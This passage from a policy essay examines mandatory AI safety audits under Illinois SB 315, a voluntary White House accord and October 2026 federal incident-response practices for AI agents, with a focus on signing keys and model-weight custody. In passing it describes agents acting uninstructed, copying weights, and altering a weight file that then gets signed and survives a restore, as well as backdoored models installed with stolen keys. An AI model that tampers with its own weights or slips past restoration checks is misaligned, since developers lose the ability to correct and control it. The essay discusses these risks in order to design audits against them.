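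The results go to the board committee, with no stated duty to publish them. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports. A signatory could keep its promise with either a thorough investigation or a brief one, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

### Could a federal audit replace the Illinois one?

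Congress has considered a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). It was still a bill when she wrote in August.

SB 315 lets Illinois accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, which could replace the state's audit. To qualify, the federal text must require independent audits of how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and reports critical safety incidents. The conditions do not mention weight security, but the federal text must address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Illinois law, and the state could read this as including weight security. If it did not, a developer could avoid the Illinois audit of weight security by complying with a federal text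 that doesn't require one.

Neither the White House accord nor the agencies' October guidance should qualify. Both are voluntary, so they do not require an audit of anyone.

De Mooy mainly discusses a separate federal process in which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The government has not published its criteria. She proposes keeping specific technical findings secret while publishing how many models the government reviews, how long the reviews take and what it decides. The same division between secret and published information would work for audits of keys.

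### The October incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents do things nobody told them to do. The agencies recommend that developers work with independent external auditors and evaluators to assess their controls, monitoring and procedures for detecting incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

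The agencies want developers to give agents as little access as possible and to pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy model weights. After an incident, developers should revoke every credential the agent accessed and rebuild their systems, including the weights, from "verified baselines", according to the National Law Review.

A signature can verify model weights only if an AI agent could not have used the signing key. If an agent alters a file of weights and has the developer's signing service sign it, a developer that restores every file with a valid signature will reinstall the altered one. An auditor could check for this by confirming that the developer keeps a list of approved hashes where its agents can't write, and by comparing the signing log with that list before anyone restarts the system.

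The agencies' definition of an incident covers only "uninstructed" actions, and it classes the behaviour of a deliberately backdoored model as instructed. If a thief used a stolen signing key to install such a model, its actions would fall outside this definition and be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which there is other guidance. A developer with separate teams for the two kinds of incident would need to make one of them responsible for the signing key.

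In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder points out another gap. The practices call for monitoring the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but not the identities and access tokens that agents use. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in finding gaps, but his point is a good one because a KMS uses the requester's identity to determine whether to decrypt. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the document does refer readers to separate guidance on protecting identity tokens.

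MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to revise its general incident guidance, and possibly its logging guidance, to cover events in a model's life cycle and where the model came from. Auditors would benefit if the revisions included a standard record of each signature and decryption.

The *National Law Review* article predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If they do, ignoring them could count against a developer in court, even though they are voluntary.

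### The case for mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that developers should not be the only judges of their own safety. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from developers' own documents to independent verification. The Daily Herald reported that Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, where governments responded to real dangers with safeguards instead of bans. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that Governor Pritzker would have preferred a federal law but said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass one.

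*AI Audits* adds that regulators, customers and insurers are more likely to believe an outsider's findings, and that an audit gives a company's own board a list of gaps it can pay to fix. It cites North American electricity grids after the 2003 blackout and car emissions after Volkswagen's cheating as cases where independent checks improved on self-certification. It acknowledges that nobody can be sure how much audits would help with AI. The comparison with car emissions, like the one with smokestacks in Gujarat, is limited because key custody is harder to re-measure than emissions.

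The case for compulsory audits is strongest where a developer has a reason not to examine its own key management, as Microsoft did after its key-replacement outage. A compulsory audit would have brought in someone each year with the right to ask about the keys, though that person might still have missed the problem.

### The case against

Developers complain most often about having to follow different state laws, which vary in their definitions, deadlines and publication rules and may require them to present the same evidence several times. *AI Audits* replies that a company could compile one file for each model, using the EU's Model Report as a template, and add whatever each state requires. This reply is convincing for key custody, because a developer's KMS policy and signing log are the same for every regulator.

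Another objection is that compulsory audits encourage box-ticking, because a company that must buy an audit it doesn't want has an incentive to choose a cheap one that finds nothing. The allegations against Delve describe what such a market might look like. This objection supports supervising auditors more than it supports abolishing the requirement, but that supervision does not exist yet, and the audits begin in 2028.

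Audits can also expose secrets, although the Illinois rules on redaction and document handling should be enough to protect keys. Trump argued more broadly that AI companies should police themselves. But the six companies committed to external audits "regardless of whether this is required" and accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the accord into law. They would therefore struggle to argue that outside audits are unworkable in principle.

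The political difficulty of requiring audits seems to have been overstated. *AI Audits* suggests that legislators in several states had dropped audits to help their bills pass. Yet SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The Illinois law's most serious weakness is that it can penalise a developer for being specific. A company that publishes a schedule for replacing keys can fail its audit, while one that promises "appropriate" security probably can't. Before the law passed, Anthropic had, for its own reasons, replaced a fixed list of required controls with more general wording. Legislators could reduce the problem by restoring the HB 3506 clause on unclear promises, or by adding a short list of minimum controls like the EU's, including two-party authorisation for signing keys.
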